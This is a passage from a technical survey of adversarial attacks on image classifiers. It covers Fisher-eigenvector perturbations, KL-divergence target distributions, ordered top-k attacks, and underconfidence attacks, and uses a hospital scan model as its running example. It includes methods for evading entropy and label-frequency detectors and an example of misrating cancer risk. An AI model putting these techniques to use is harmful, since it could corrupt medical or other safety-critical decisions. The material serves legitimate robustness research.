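As confidence approaches 1, F shrinks. It is 0.21 at p = 0.7, 0.0099 at p = 0.99 and 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. A logit change of 0.5 produces a KL of about 0.026, 0.0012 and 0.00001 at these three confidence levels. An attack that relies on F therefore gets very little signal from the model's most confident predictions.

These predictions may still be easy to change, because the approximation holds only for small changes in the logits. Suppose p is 0.99 and an attack changes the logit difference by 10. The approximation gives a KL of 0.50 in either direction. The exact KL is 5.30 if the attack lowers the difference and so reverses the prediction, but 0.09 if it raises the difference.

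Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue* that overconfident predictions are especially vulnerable. They calculate the Fisher matrix for the output probabilities instead of the input. The sum of its diagonal entries is Σₖ 1/pₖ, which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, so they add it to the training loss as a penalty. But the attacker changes the input, and softmax converts a small logit change into a probability change p(1 − p) times as large. With two classes, the sum is 1/(p(1 − p)). Multiplying it by the square of the softmax factor gives p(1 − p), which shrinks as the prediction becomes more confident. The sum therefore does not show that a confident prediction is easier to attack through the input.

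### Pseudo-attacks and the combined objective

In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to "pseudo-attacks". These perturbations raise the loss considerably without changing the label or the model's "confidence structure". Suppose the hospital's scan is benign and an attack changes the output to (0.45, 0.35, 0.20). The loss rises from 0.36 to 0.80, but the label stays the same. The attack still succeeds if its aim was to send more scans to doctors rather than to cause a wrong diagnosis.

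The definition is also hard to satisfy in full, because a large rise in cross-entropy always changes the confidence structure, at least for the true class. Each rise of 1 divides that class's probability by about 2.7.

As evidence, Wei and colleagues plot the model's confidence after the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard method for changing a model's predicted label. Confidence stays near 1 for many attacked images. However, the plot shows the probability of whichever class ranks first, so the model may be confidently mislabeling some of these images, which would mean the attack succeeded on them.

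Their first remedy, SPP, combines the loss on the true label y with the KL from the clean prediction:

maximise cross-entropy(y, p(x + δ)) + w · KL(p(x)‖p(x + δ))

Both terms average ln p(x + δ) over a fixed distribution, so they merge into one. Apart from a constant and a scale factor, the objective is the forward KL from a single target:

q = (y + w · p(x)) / (1 + w)

With w = 1 and a benign scan, q is (0.85, 0.10, 0.05), a softened version of the true label. The gradient at the clean input is p − y for any w, so the attack needs no random start and takes the same first step as an ordinary attack on the label. If the model is correct and almost certain, p(x) nearly equals y, so the later steps are also nearly the same. The combined objective can therefore add little on the high-confidence predictions that concern Wei and colleagues most.

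### Following the leading eigenvector

Their second method, SCP, uses the Fisher approximation directly. If the ℓ₂ norm (length) of δ can be at most ε, the perturbation that maximises δᵀFδ is the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue, λmax, scaled to length ε. An eigenvector of F is a vector that F only stretches or shrinks. The resulting KL is about ½ε²λmax.

Miyato and colleagues found this direction by power iteration in their 2017 paper. They start with a random unit vector d, multiply it by F, rescale the result to length 1 and repeat, so d turns towards the leading eigenvector. They don't need to build F, because the gradient of KL at a tiny displacement ξd is approximately ξFd. One round was enough for training, but their ξ of 10⁻⁶ may be too small for an attacker. On a CIFAR-10 image it changes each of the 3,072 pixel values by about 2 × 10⁻⁸, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds away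 most changes of that size in the brighter pixels.

*The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2018) uses the eigenvector itself as the direction of the attack. On CIFAR-10, this attack needed only slightly smaller perturbations than a single gradient step, with an average ℓ₂ norm of 1.06 instead of 1.11. The small difference makes sense, because the eigenvector lies along the same line as the gradient of the loss when there are two classes, and the two can differ only when there are more.

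Wei and colleagues calculate the eigenvector from a much smaller matrix:

1. Calculate gₖ for each of the K classes and make these gradients the columns of a matrix Q.
2. Put the K probabilities on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, so that F = QΛQᵀ.
3. Form B = Λ^½ QᵀQ Λ^½, which has only K rows and K columns.
4. Find the leading eigenvector v of B, with Bv = λv.
5. Calculate QΛ^½v and scale it to the budget.

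The last step works because F(QΛ^½v) = QΛ^½(Bv) = λ(QΛ^½v), so QΛ^½v is an eigenvector of F with the same eigenvalue. For CIFAR-10, F has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or about 9.4 million, while B has 100. The attacker still has to compute one gradient per class, which means ten for CIFAR-10, about as many as in ten-step PGD, but 200 for Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs.

### Results on three image collections

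Wei and colleagues used both methods for adversarial training, with a budget of 8/255, and then attacked the trained models. These are the accuracies of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Clean images | Ten-step Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack (ℓ₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the true label | 78.87% | 46.20% | 62.37% |
| TRADES | 80.72% | 48.74% | 64.93% |
| SPP (combined objective) | 81.90% | 60.33% | 70.15% |
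| SCP (leading eigenvector) | 82.69% | 55.25% | 70.47% |

SCP and SPP both clearly beat the older methods. SCP leads SPP by 0.3 points under AutoAttack, but SPP leads by 5.1 points under Carlini–Wagner. AutoAttack is normally the harder test, but it lowered accuracy less here, probably because the two tests used different budgets. The AutoAttack budget was 0.5 in the ℓ₂ norm, which changes each value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.3 colour steps if spread evenly. The usual ℓ∞ test allows changes of up to 8 steps, so these accuracies are not comparable with Zhang and colleagues' 56.61%.

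On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, AutoAttack changed 24.59% of the SCP model's correct answers to wrong ones. For the eight older training methods, the figure was between 24.84% and 38.62%. On Tiny-ImageNet, SPP had the higher accuracy under AutoAttack at all three network depths, such as 24.93% against 24.32% on ResNet-50.

Wei and colleagues suggest that the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet make the estimate of F noisy, but this is doubtful because their method sums over all the classes and so calculates F exactly for each image. They also suggest two more plausible explanations, that the model fits Tiny-ImageNet poorly and that SCP takes only one step while SPP takes several. Every training method did worse on a vision transformer than on the other networks. The transformer's gradients varied more from batch to batch, which would make any single direction less reliable.

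It is unclear how much of SPP's gain comes from the KL term. Wei and colleagues present PGD training as "cross-entropy only" and TRADES as "KL only", but TRADES also trains on clean images with a different loss, so the comparison changes more than the attack's objective. They also found that varying the weight of the KL term from 0.1 to 2 made little difference, which suggests that the term probably accounts for little of the eight-point gain over PGD.

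SCP training also lowered the median λmax to 0.029, from 0.144 with PGD and 0.301 with TRADES. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that SCP training flattens the model's most sensitive direction. But λmax also falls when a model becomes more confident. Doubling the logits of a two-class model with p = 0.99 divides λmax by about 24 without changing any decision, so the measurement is hard to interpret without knowing the models' confidence.

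### One eigenvector, two opposite attacks

If v is an eigenvector, so is −v, and both give δᵀFδ the same value. One may lower the probability of the true class while the other raises it. The toy scan from the previous section, whose two pixels change the logits by (−10, 2, −4) and (3, 6, −6) per unit of brightness, shows how different the results can be. The variances and covariance of these changes give

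F = [23.4, 2.7; 2.7, 9.81]

Its largest eigenvalue is 23.9, with the eigenvector (0.98, 0.19). With an ℓ₂ budget of 0.12, the attacker can add this direction to the scan or subtract it:

| Perturbation | Approximate KL | Exact KL | Output (benign, malignant, inflamed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +(0.118, 0.023) | 0.172 | 0.211 | (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) |
| −(0.118, 0.023) | 0.172 | 0.131 | (0.87, 0.06, 0.08) |

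Adding the eigenvector changes the diagnosis to malignant. Subtracting it makes the model surer that the tissue is benign.

Zhao and colleagues noticed this problem in 2018. Their algorithm reverses the perturbation if it doesn't raise the loss on the true label. Wei and colleagues' published algorithm has no such check, so it uses whichever sign the eigenvector routine returns. With the wrong sign, SCP trains the model on an image that is easier to classify than the original.

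The plot of attacked CIFAR-10 images shows confidence falling sharply under SCP, so the sign may often be correct in practice. However, the plot is weak evidence because the clean images already have confidences close to 1, so a further rise would be almost invisible.

An attacker can fix this with little computation by running the model on both x + v and x − v and keeping the input that suits the attack. They can compare the losses if they have the true label. Otherwise, they can compare the probabilities of the predicted class, choosing the input with the lower probability to reduce the model's confidence or the higher one to increase it. In the toy example, choosing the input with the larger exact KL also selects the change to malignant, but this rule is less reliable because a rise in confidence can also produce a large KL.

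## What happens when the target lies on the classes the model did not predict?

Pushing the output away from the clean prediction does not control where it ends up, and may only increase the model's confidence in the same class. An attacker can avoid this by choosing a target distribution with little or no probability on the predicted class and minimising the forward KL divergence to it. The predicted label then changes if the output gets close enough to the target. How the target spreads its probability over the other classes determines the model's confidence in the new label.

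This attack doesn't need the true label either, so it may correct the model if the clean prediction was wrong.

### Choosing what replaces the prediction

The hospital's scan has a clean output of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) for benign, malignant and inflamed. The simplest target is uniform over the two classes the model did not predict, (0, 0.50, 0.50). An attacker who wants to keep the model's ranking of those two classes can instead rescale their clean probabilities to add up to 1, which gives (0, 0.67, 0.33). A permuted target reorders the clean probabilities among the classes. For example, swapping the top two gives (0.20, 0.70, 0.10).

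The attacker can also put all the target probability on one chosen class, as in (0, 1, 0). This is the ordinary targeted attack. Tondi, Pancino and colleagues (2025) point out in *JMA A General Algorithm to Craft Nearly Optimal Targeted Adversarial Examples* that it concentrates on raising the probability of that class. An ordered top-k target instead specifies which classes should come first, second and so on down to place k. For example, (0, 0.40, 0.60) ranks inflamed first and malignant second.

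All these targets favour some wrong answer. A target that is uniform over every class, like the one in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017), includes the predicted class, so pushing the output towards it only makes the model less confident.

*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) takes its target from real images of the class the attacker wants, rather than from a list of numbers set by hand. The method trains a generator whose altered images match the real ones in another network's internal representation, and its loss adds the KL divergences in both directions.

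### Splitting the divergence in two

Let c be the predicted class, and let p̃ be the output restricted to the other classes and rescaled, so that p̃ₖ = pₖ / (1 − p_c). If the target gives c no probability, then

KL(q‖p) = Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ / pₖ) = Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ / ((1 − p_c) p̃ₖ)) = −ln(1 − p_c) + KL(q‖p̃)

where the sums run over the non-predicted classes. The removal term, −ln(1 − p_c), falls as the predicted class loses probability. The shape term, KL(q‖p̃), measures how far the remaining probability is from the mix the attacker wants.

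For the scan and the target (0, 0.50, 0.50), the removal term is −ln 0.30 = 1.204. The rescaled output is (0.67, 0.33), so the shape term is 0.059 and the total is 1.263. Nearly all of the divergence comes from the 70% probability the model gives to the benign class.

If the target leaves some probability q_c on the predicted class, the removal term becomes a KL divergence between two outcomes, "class c" and "any other class". The shape term is then multiplied by 1 − q_c:

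KL(q‖p) = q_c ln(q_c / p_c) + (1 − q_c) ln((1 − q_c) / (1 − p_c)) + (1 − q_c) KL(q̃‖p̃)

The next table applies both formulas to the scan. The last column shows the output after two steps of size 1, each subtracting the gradient p − q from the logits.

| Target | q | Removal | Shape | Total | Output after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the others | (0, 0.50, 0.50) | 1.204 | 0.059 | 1.263 | (0.300, 0.425, 0.275) |
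| Clean probabilities rescaled | (0, 0.67, 0.33) | 1.204 | 0 | 1.204 | (0.284, 0.526, 0.190) |
| Top two swapped | (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) | 0.534 | 0.092 | 0.626 | (0.365, 0.522, 0.114) |
| Malignant only | (0, 1, 0) | 1.204 | 0.405 | 1.609 | (0.224, 0.698, 0.078) |
| Inflamed, then malignant | (0, 0.40, 0.60) | 1.204 | 0.148 | 1.352 | (0.303, 0.364, 0.333) |

With the uniform target, the first step gives about (0.453, 0.352, 0.195), so the label is still benign. The second step changes the label to malignant, which is wrong, but the confidence is only 0.425, so the hospital would send the scan to a doctor at either of its thresholds. With the target on malignant alone, the label changes in the first step and the confidence reaches 0.698 in the second, so the hospital would accept the answer at a threshold of 0.60. With the ordered target, it takes a third step for the probability of inflamed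 to exceed that of malignant.

The removal term on its own adds little to the ordinary untargeted attack, which raises −ln p_c. Both objectives lower p_c, so PGD takes the same step for either. But the removal term keeps a strong gradient when the model is almost certain, so rounding errors affect it less.

The choice of target therefore adds the shape term. For the rescaled target, this term is zero at the start, and the first step is the same as in an ordinary untargeted attack. After that, the ordinary attack pushes each rival up in proportion to its current probability, so a rival that gets ahead is pushed even harder. The rescaled target, by contrast, stays fixed and holds such a rival back.

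### Why spreading the target can protect the label

Suppose a model has ten classes and gives the predicted class probability p_c, and the attack spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other nine. Each of them gets (1 − p_c)/9, so the label changes only when p_c falls below 0.1. With a thousand classes, that threshold drops to 0.001. If one other class receives all the remaining probability instead, the label changes as soon as p_c falls below 0.5.

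The spread target also closes the gap between the predicted class and its rivals more slowly than a single-rival target does. If a ten-class output puts 0.91 on the predicted class and 0.01 on each of the others, the predicted logit is ln 91 = 4.51 above each rival. One unit step towards a single rival reduces that rival's gap by 1.90, while one unit step towards the even spread reduces every gap by 1.01. On a real network, the perturbation would have to reduce all nine gaps at once, which may not be possible.

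However, an attacker who targets a single rival may pick the wrong one. For the scan, the forward KL is 1.609 if the target is malignant but 2.303 if it is inflamed. Trying each rival in turn avoids this mistake but multiplies the computing time. With a spread target, the attacker doesn't have to choose. Rescaling the clean probabilities is a reasonable compromise because it gives the most weight to the rival that is already most probable.

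No published experiment appears to compare uniform, rescaled, permuted and one-class targets on the same images and with the same budget. The nearest evidence comes from *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023), which alters a model's weights instead of its input to find models that disagree with the original. Maximising the KL divergence from the original prediction led to similar solutions in every search. Attacking individual classes worked better, so the paper runs one search per class. This suggests that targeting a single class works better than maximising divergence with no target class, but the paper doesn't test a target spread over several classes, and input attacks may behave differently.

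### Reversing the sign

An attacker who wants to make the model more confident might instead maximise the divergence from a target on the classes it did not predict. With the target (0, 0.50, 0.50), one unit step in this direction from the clean scan changes the output to (0.868, 0.091, 0.041), so the model becomes more confident that the tissue is benign.

But the sum has two terms, and the attack can raise either. The shape term grows without limit if any class in the target loses all its probability, whatever happens to the predicted class:

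| Output | Effect | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | none | 1.263 | 0.349 |
| (0.95, 0.025, 0.025) | confidence up | 2.996 | 0.593 |
| (0.70, 0.2999, 0.0001) | confidence unchanged, inflamed removed | 4.514 | 0.428 |
| (0.05, 0.9499, 0.0001) | label changed, inflamed removed | 3.938 | 0.226 |

Forward KL gives its highest score to an output that leaves the confidence at 0.70 and only rules out inflammation. It also scores a confident change to malignant above a rise in confidence to 0.95. Gradient steps on the logits would not normally lead to these outputs, because they always raise the predicted logit, but a network may have no input change that does this. The Jensen–Shannon divergence ranks the four outputs in the order this attacker wants, since it reaches its maximum of ln 2 only when the predicted class has all the probability. An attacker could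 also drop the shape term and maximise −ln(1 − p_c) alone.

The same effect weakens attacks that maximise the divergence from a softened label. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Training* (2020) replaces the one-hot true label in PGD with a smoothed one, using a parameter α that runs from 0 (the ordinary attack) to 1. More smoothing lowered the attack's success rate on both a standard model and an adversarially trained one.

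The gradient p − q suggests why. When an attacker maximises forward KL, the true class's logit goes up whenever the target gives that class less probability than the model does. If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.99, a smoothed label that gives it 0.98 is enough to make the attack strengthen the correct prediction. The comparison on the standard model therefore uses α values from 0.00001 to 0.01. The paper presents this sensitivity as an advantage, because α lets the attacker set the attack's strength. An attack that measures KL from the model's own prediction has no such control.

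### Ordered lists of wrong answers

A system may show its user several candidate answers, so changing only the first may not be enough. In *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation*, Zhang and Wu measured how the true class ranked after successful attacks on ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. The true class was still among the top five in 87.0% of cases after a long Carlini–Wagner attack, but in only 6.7% after ten-step PGD, which needed much larger perturbations.

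Their own attack specifies the first k places and minimises the KL divergence to a target built from logits:

1. Give the class wanted in first place a logit of 10.
2. Lower the logit by 0.3 for each further place on the list.
3. Give every other class a logit of at most about 1, which is higher if its name is close in meaning to the names on the list.
4. Apply softmax to obtain q.

When the target ranks five classes, the first gets a probability of about 0.33, each of the next four gets about 26% less than the one before, and the remaining 995 classes share a few per cent at most. So the attack aims for a wrong answer with fairly low confidence. Zhang and Wu count it as successful if the five classes come out in the target order, whatever their probabilities.

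These attacks use reverse KL, KL(p‖q), which is finite here because no class has a target of zero. It splits like forward KL, except that the weight on the shape term is 1 − p_c, which changes during the attack. While the model still gives its original class a probability p_c of 0.99, the shape term for the other classes has a weight of only 0.01.

The attack has no fixed budget. It minimises the ℓ₂ norm of the perturbation plus a multiple of the divergence, and tries nine values of that multiple. The baseline is an extension of the Carlini–Wagner loss, which penalises any logit that is out of order. Zhang and Wu tested both on 1,000 images with randomly chosen lists. These are the average results for ResNet-50, with the mean ℓ₂ norm of the successful perturbations in brackets:

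| Places on the list | Steps for each of nine tries | Logit-margin loss | KL to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 99.9% (1.27) | 99.9% (0.70) |
| 5 | 30 | 29.3% (7.94) | 80.7% (5.13) |
| 5 | 1,000 | 100% (2.16) | 100% (1.35) |
| 10 | 100 | 11.8% (7.82) | 51.2% (6.14) |
| 10 | 1,000 | 64.5% (5.99) | 98.4% (3.45) |

The target distribution helps most when the list is long and computing time is limited. But on a third network, AOGNet, the two losses had almost the same success rate for ten places, though the KL attack still needed smaller perturbations. With twenty places or more, both largely failed.

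The choice of classes also affects how often the attack succeeds. With five classes and 30 steps, the KL attack succeeded on 99.9% of images when the list held the wrong classes the model ranked highest, but on 68.6% when it held those ranked lowest. With 1,000 steps, both rates were 100%. The gap at 30 steps fits the decomposition, in which the shape term is small if the target resembles the model's existing ranking. Zhang and Wu tested only one weight for the similarity between class names, so it is unclear whether that part of the design helps.

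In *QuadAttacK*, Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023) argue that a full target distribution imposes unnecessary constraints. An ordered list requires only that each class on it scores higher than the next, and that the last scores higher than every class not on the list. A target distribution also sets an order for the hundreds of classes that are not on the list, and it pushes probabilities towards set values even when their order is already right. They attack a whole list because a plausible one attracts less attention. For example, an attacker who wants to delay a cancer patient's treatment could change a rating of "very high risk" to "moderate, low, minimal", which looks like a coherent assessment.

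Their attack drops the divergence and treats the required order as a set of inequalities between logits. At each step it does the following:

1. Compute the image's features, the numbers that enter the network's last, linear layer.
2. Find the nearest set of features that satisfies all the inequalities. Since the last layer is linear, this is a quadratic programme, a standard problem with efficient solvers.
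3. Change the image slightly so that its features move towards that point, while keeping the perturbation small.

On ResNet-50 with a single try of 60 steps, the new attack succeeded on 99.8% of images for lists of ten, compared with 10.0% for the KL attack. It reached 94.0% for lists of fifteen and 25.5% for lists of twenty, where the older attacks failed completely. For lists of twenty, it succeeded on 91.8% of images on DenseNet-121 and 59.6% on a vision transformer. The methods performed about equally for a single target class.

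This is strong evidence for the new method but weaker evidence against target distributions, because Paniagua and colleagues changed two things at once. They replaced the divergence with inequalities and measured distance in the features instead of the output. Their comparison also stops at nine tries of 60 steps, where the KL attack reached 20.2% for lists of ten. Zhang and Wu's 98.4% with 1,000 steps suggests that the KL objective can produce such lists but takes much longer.

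### Permuted copies of the clean output

Some attackers want to disturb the rest of the output as little as possible. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained networks that turn an image into an adversarial one in a single pass. Their target distribution raises the chosen class to 1.5 times the highest clean probability, leaves the other classes unchanged, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. For the scan, with malignant as the chosen class, the target is (0.38, 0.57, 0.05).

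Baluja and Fischer chose a target that keeps the original class in second place, the opposite of what Zhang and Wu want, because it should require smaller changes to the image. They minimised the squared distance to this target instead of a divergence, together with a penalty on changes to the image. On handwritten digits, with the smallest of three penalties, their three network designs succeeded on 89.2% to 95.9% of images. The original class stayed in second place in more than 95% of these successes. With the largest penalty, the success rates fell to between 61.8% and 69.1%.

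A permuted target can also help an attack evade detection. Many detectors flag inputs whose output has unusually high entropy. Entropy depends on the probabilities but not on which classes hold them, so (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) has the same entropy, 0.802, as the clean output (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). An attack that reaches this target exactly changes the label without changing the entropy that the detector measures.

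Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, used such a target to test a defence. They moved the second most likely class to the top and minimised the forward KL using PGD with momentum. Their ℓ∞ budget was 30 colour steps, almost four times the usual 8. They attacked ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks and versions of both that estimate uncertainty by randomly switching off units. They also attacked Prior Networks, which output a distribution over output distributions.

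Their measure, the joint success rate, is the share of attacks that both change the label and pass the detector. They set the detector's threshold so that this rate equals the share of clean images the detector wrongly rejects. If the detector can't tell attacked images from clean ones, the rate is 0.5, its maximum. On CIFAR-10, after 1,000 iterations, the rate reached 0.5 against all the other models but only 0.25 against the Prior Networks. The difference was smaller on CIFAR-100.

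The permuted target is not enough here because it constrains only the probabilities, and so only the differences between logits. A Prior Network exponentiates its logits to obtain the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. Adding 5 to every logit therefore makes each parameter about 148 times larger, and the network appears far more certain. To deceive this detector, the attacker must match the absolute size of the logits as well as the differences between them.

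Malinin and Gales therefore tried permuting the Dirichlet parameters and minimising the KL divergence between the two Dirichlet distributions. This objective describes the attacker's goal more fully, but it produced weaker attacks. They suggest that sharp distributions centred on different classes barely overlap, which makes the divergence hard to minimise. Their strongest attack was therefore the one on the ordinary probabilities, and a better way to optimise the fuller objective might raise the 0.25.

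### Shaping the other classes in a universal perturbation

The split between removal and shape also appears in work on universal perturbations, single patterns that an attacker adds to every image. In *Exploring Non-target Knowledge for Improving Ensemble Universal Adversarial Attacks*, Weng, Luo and colleagues trained such a pattern on three networks at once, hoping it would also fool networks the attacker can't inspect. VGG16 dominated the result. When they fed the pattern alone to the networks, the correlation between VGG16's logits and the combined logits was 1.00, compared with about 0.7 for the other two.

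To balance the networks, they added the KL divergence between the combined output and each network's own output. The target distribution is the combined output, which changes as the attack proceeds. The class they treat separately is the one the attack is promoting, whether the attacker chose it or the altered image produced it. In the previous examples, it was the class the model predicted at first.

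In their formula, the weight on the shape term is the combined probability of all the other classes. As the attack succeeds, the promoted class's probability approaches 1 and this weight approaches 0. When that probability is 0.999, differences among the other classes count for only a thousandth of their full value. Weng and colleagues therefore removed the promoted class, rescaled the remaining probabilities and used only the KL divergence between the rescaled distributions.

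They tested the patterns on 50,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 10 colour steps. The table shows average success rates on the three training networks and on eight others. In the untargeted attack any change of label counts, while in the targeted one the network has to answer "sea lion":

| Attack and networks | No KL | Full KL | KL over the other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, training networks | 79.6% | 83.6% | 88.5% |
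| Untargeted, other networks | 67.8% | 70.8% | 75.9% |
| Targeted, training networks | 51.4% | 63.1% | 65.2% |
| Targeted, other networks | 18.8% | 27.7% | 32.7% |

Dropping the promoted class raised the average success rate on networks outside the training set by about five points compared with the full KL. Success on VGG16, the dominant network, fell from 95.8% to 90.9% in the untargeted attack and from 81.6% to 66.0% in the targeted one, but the gains on other networks were larger.

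These results show that the probabilities of the minor classes carry information an attacker can use, and that ordinary KL gives little weight to them once one class dominates. The gain came from making three networks agree, so the results don't show that steering those probabilities towards a fixed target would help.

### Controlling label frequencies instead of one output

A target distribution can also describe how often a model gives each label over many inputs, rather than the probabilities an attack aims for in a single output. Suppose the hospital's model returns (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) for each of ten scans. It labels every scan benign, so the label frequencies are (1, 0, 0). If the model instead labels seven scans benign, two malignant and one inflamed, each with complete certainty, the frequencies are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), although no single output has those probabilities.

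Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions*, developed attacks on these frequencies. Ordinary attacks tend to produce some wrong labels much more often than others, and a defender who counts labels might notice. The method can use any targeted attack:

1. Run the targeted attack on the input once for every class, and record which classes it can reach within the budget.
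2. Look up the input's current label in a transition matrix T, whose entries are the probabilities of moving from each label to each other label. Set the entries for unreachable classes to zero and rescale the row.
3. Draw a class at random from that row and submit the matching altered input.

T is the solution to a linear programme that minimises T's diagonal entries, which are the probabilities of leaving a label unchanged. The constraint is that the original frequencies multiplied by T must equal the target frequencies.

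Suppose 70% of the hospital's scans are benign, 20% are malignant and 10% are inflamed, and the attacker wants to keep these proportions. The attack can relabel all the malignant and inflamed scans as benign, so 30% of all scans are falsely labelled benign. Another 40% must be benign scans that keep their label, which brings the benign total back to 70%. The attack relabels the remaining benign scans, 30% of all scans, as malignant or inflamed in a 2 to 1 ratio. If the attack can reach every class, 60% of the labels are then wrong while the monthly totals look normal.

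Vadillo and colleagues tested four ways of constructing T on a twelve-class classifier of spoken commands. They drew 100 target distributions at random, used 500 recordings per class to compute the matrices and tested them on another 500. The simplest version, which ignores how easily the attack can reach each class, matched the targets least closely. With the other three and a budget of at least 0.05, the largest error for any class was below 0.09 on average, and the mean error was below 0.03.

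Controlling the frequencies barely reduced the attack's success rate in three of the four versions. With a budget of 0.1, these three changed the label of 92.3% of the recordings, while the underlying attack could change at most 92.5%. The fourth version matched the target frequencies most closely but changed only 85.2%. Fifty recordings per class were enough to compute useful matrices. Most of the computation goes into running one attack per class on each input, which becomes demanding for a model with a thousand classes.

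The journal version, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2023), adds a classifier of emotions in tweets and shows that the attack can evade methods that detect shifts in label frequencies. The attack is hidden only in the overall label frequencies, so a detector that examines inputs one at a time is just as likely to catch each altered recording as it would be if the attacker had used the underlying targeted attack alone.

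## How can an attack make a model doubt a correct answer?

An underconfidence attack lowers the model's confidence and leaves its answer alone. For the hospital's scan, the attacker solves

minimise D(p(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and benign remaining the most probable class

where D is some quantity that falls as the model becomes less sure. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) treats the result as the upper end of an uncertainty span, the range of uncertainty an attacker can produce around one input. Overconfidence attacks mark the lower end.

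The two main choices for D are the gap between the top two classes and the distance from the uniform distribution. Researchers have tried these because minimising the probability of the predicted class, p_c, amounts to an ordinary untargeted attack, which soon changes the label.

### Closing the gap

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, minimise the gap between the predicted class c and its closest rival:

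gap = p_c − max(pⱼ), taken over all classes j other than c

For the clean scan, the gap between the model's top two class probabilities is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. The underconfidence attack, one of four kinds of calibration attack in the paper, alters the input a little at a time. It keeps a change only if the gap narrows and the label stays the same, and stops once the gap is below 0.01.

The label check is essential, because the gap doesn't have its minimum at a tie. It turns negative when the rival overtakes and reaches −1 when the model is certain of the rival. With the check, the attack ends near a tie. If the top two classes hold nearly all the probability, each finishes at about 0.5. The confidence can end lower if other classes have a share, but the objective does little to increase that share:

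| Output (benign, malignant, inflamed) | Confidence | Gap | Reverse KL to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.297 |
| (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.356 |
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 0.90 | −0.85 | 0.704 |

An attacker who minimises the gap would choose the second output over the third, although the third has the lower confidence.

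Obadinma and colleagues used a black-box attack that needs only the model's probabilities to lower confidence on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Average confidence fell from 0.916 to 0.465 for a ResNet-50 and from 0.882 to 0.404 for a vision transformer. A uniform output would have a confidence of 0.01.

### Approaching the uniform distribution

Alternatively, the attack can minimise the reverse KL to the uniform distribution u. This equals ln K − H(p), so the attack maximises the entropy. The reverse KL is lowest when the confidence is 1/K, which is one third for the scan. A confident wrong answer now scores worse than the clean prediction, as the last row of the table shows. But the near tie in the second row also has a higher reverse KL than the clean prediction, so an attacker who maximises entropy would reject it even though its confidence is 0.20 lower.

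The two objectives also behave differently near a tie. With g for the gap and r for the closest rival, the gradient of the gap at the logits is

∂g/∂z_c = p_c(1 − g), ∂g/∂zᵣ = −pᵣ(1 + g), ∂g/∂zₖ = −pₖg for every other class

When g reaches zero, the gradient for the top two classes is still large, so the next step carries the rival past the predicted class. The reverse KL treats two equally probable classes alike and has no gradient that would separate them. Starting from the clean scan and subtracting the gradient from the logits once per step gives these outputs:

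| Step | Minimising the gap | Minimising reverse KL to uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.568, 0.311, 0.121) | (0.593, 0.272, 0.135) |
| 2 | (0.389, 0.480, 0.131), label lost | (0.505, 0.327, 0.169) |
| 3 | | (0.447, 0.353, 0.200) |

An attacker who works on images can undo the second step and try a smaller one. The gap attack would then end near (0.435, 0.435, 0.130).

The value of the extra drop towards 1/K depends on the system. If the hospital sends every scan with a confidence below 0.60 to a doctor, a near tie is enough. The uniform target is more useful against systems with many classes and a low threshold, but it may need a larger perturbation because the attack has to raise the probabilities of all the other classes together. When the model is almost certain, forward KL is the better loss to start with, because the gradient of reverse KL is close to zero.

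*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) applies the uniform target to a small Bayesian network, which averages its predictions over many plausible settings of the weights. The attack raised the entropy on images of handwritten digits. It was harder to lower the entropy on images of a kind the network had not been trained on.

### Building a margin into the target

A uniform target has an awkward property: at the exact minimum, every class ties and the label is arbitrary. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, deal with this by adding the cross-entropy to the true label y:

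minimise H(y, p) + λ · H(u, p)

As in Wei and colleagues' combined objective, the two terms merge into the forward KL from a single target:

q = (y + λu) / (1 + λ)

The true class gets a target probability of (1 + λ/K)/(1 + λ) and every other class gets (λ/K)/(1 + λ), so the true class leads each of the others by a margin of 1/(1 + λ). With ten classes and λ = 5, the true class has 0.25 and the others about 0.083 each. For the hospital's three classes and the same λ, the target is about (0.444, 0.278, 0.278).

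A larger λ lowers the target confidence but also shrinks the margin. Cheng and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 on a CIFAR-10 model and chose 5. They found that accuracy fell as λ rose, because the attack doesn't reach its target exactly and a small error can change the label when the margin is small. In one of their examples, a photograph of a Samoyed, the confidence dropped from 40.1% to 2.3% and the label stayed correct. If λ was 5 there too, the target confidence with a thousand classes was 16.8%, so the attack can end up far from its target confidence without changing the label.

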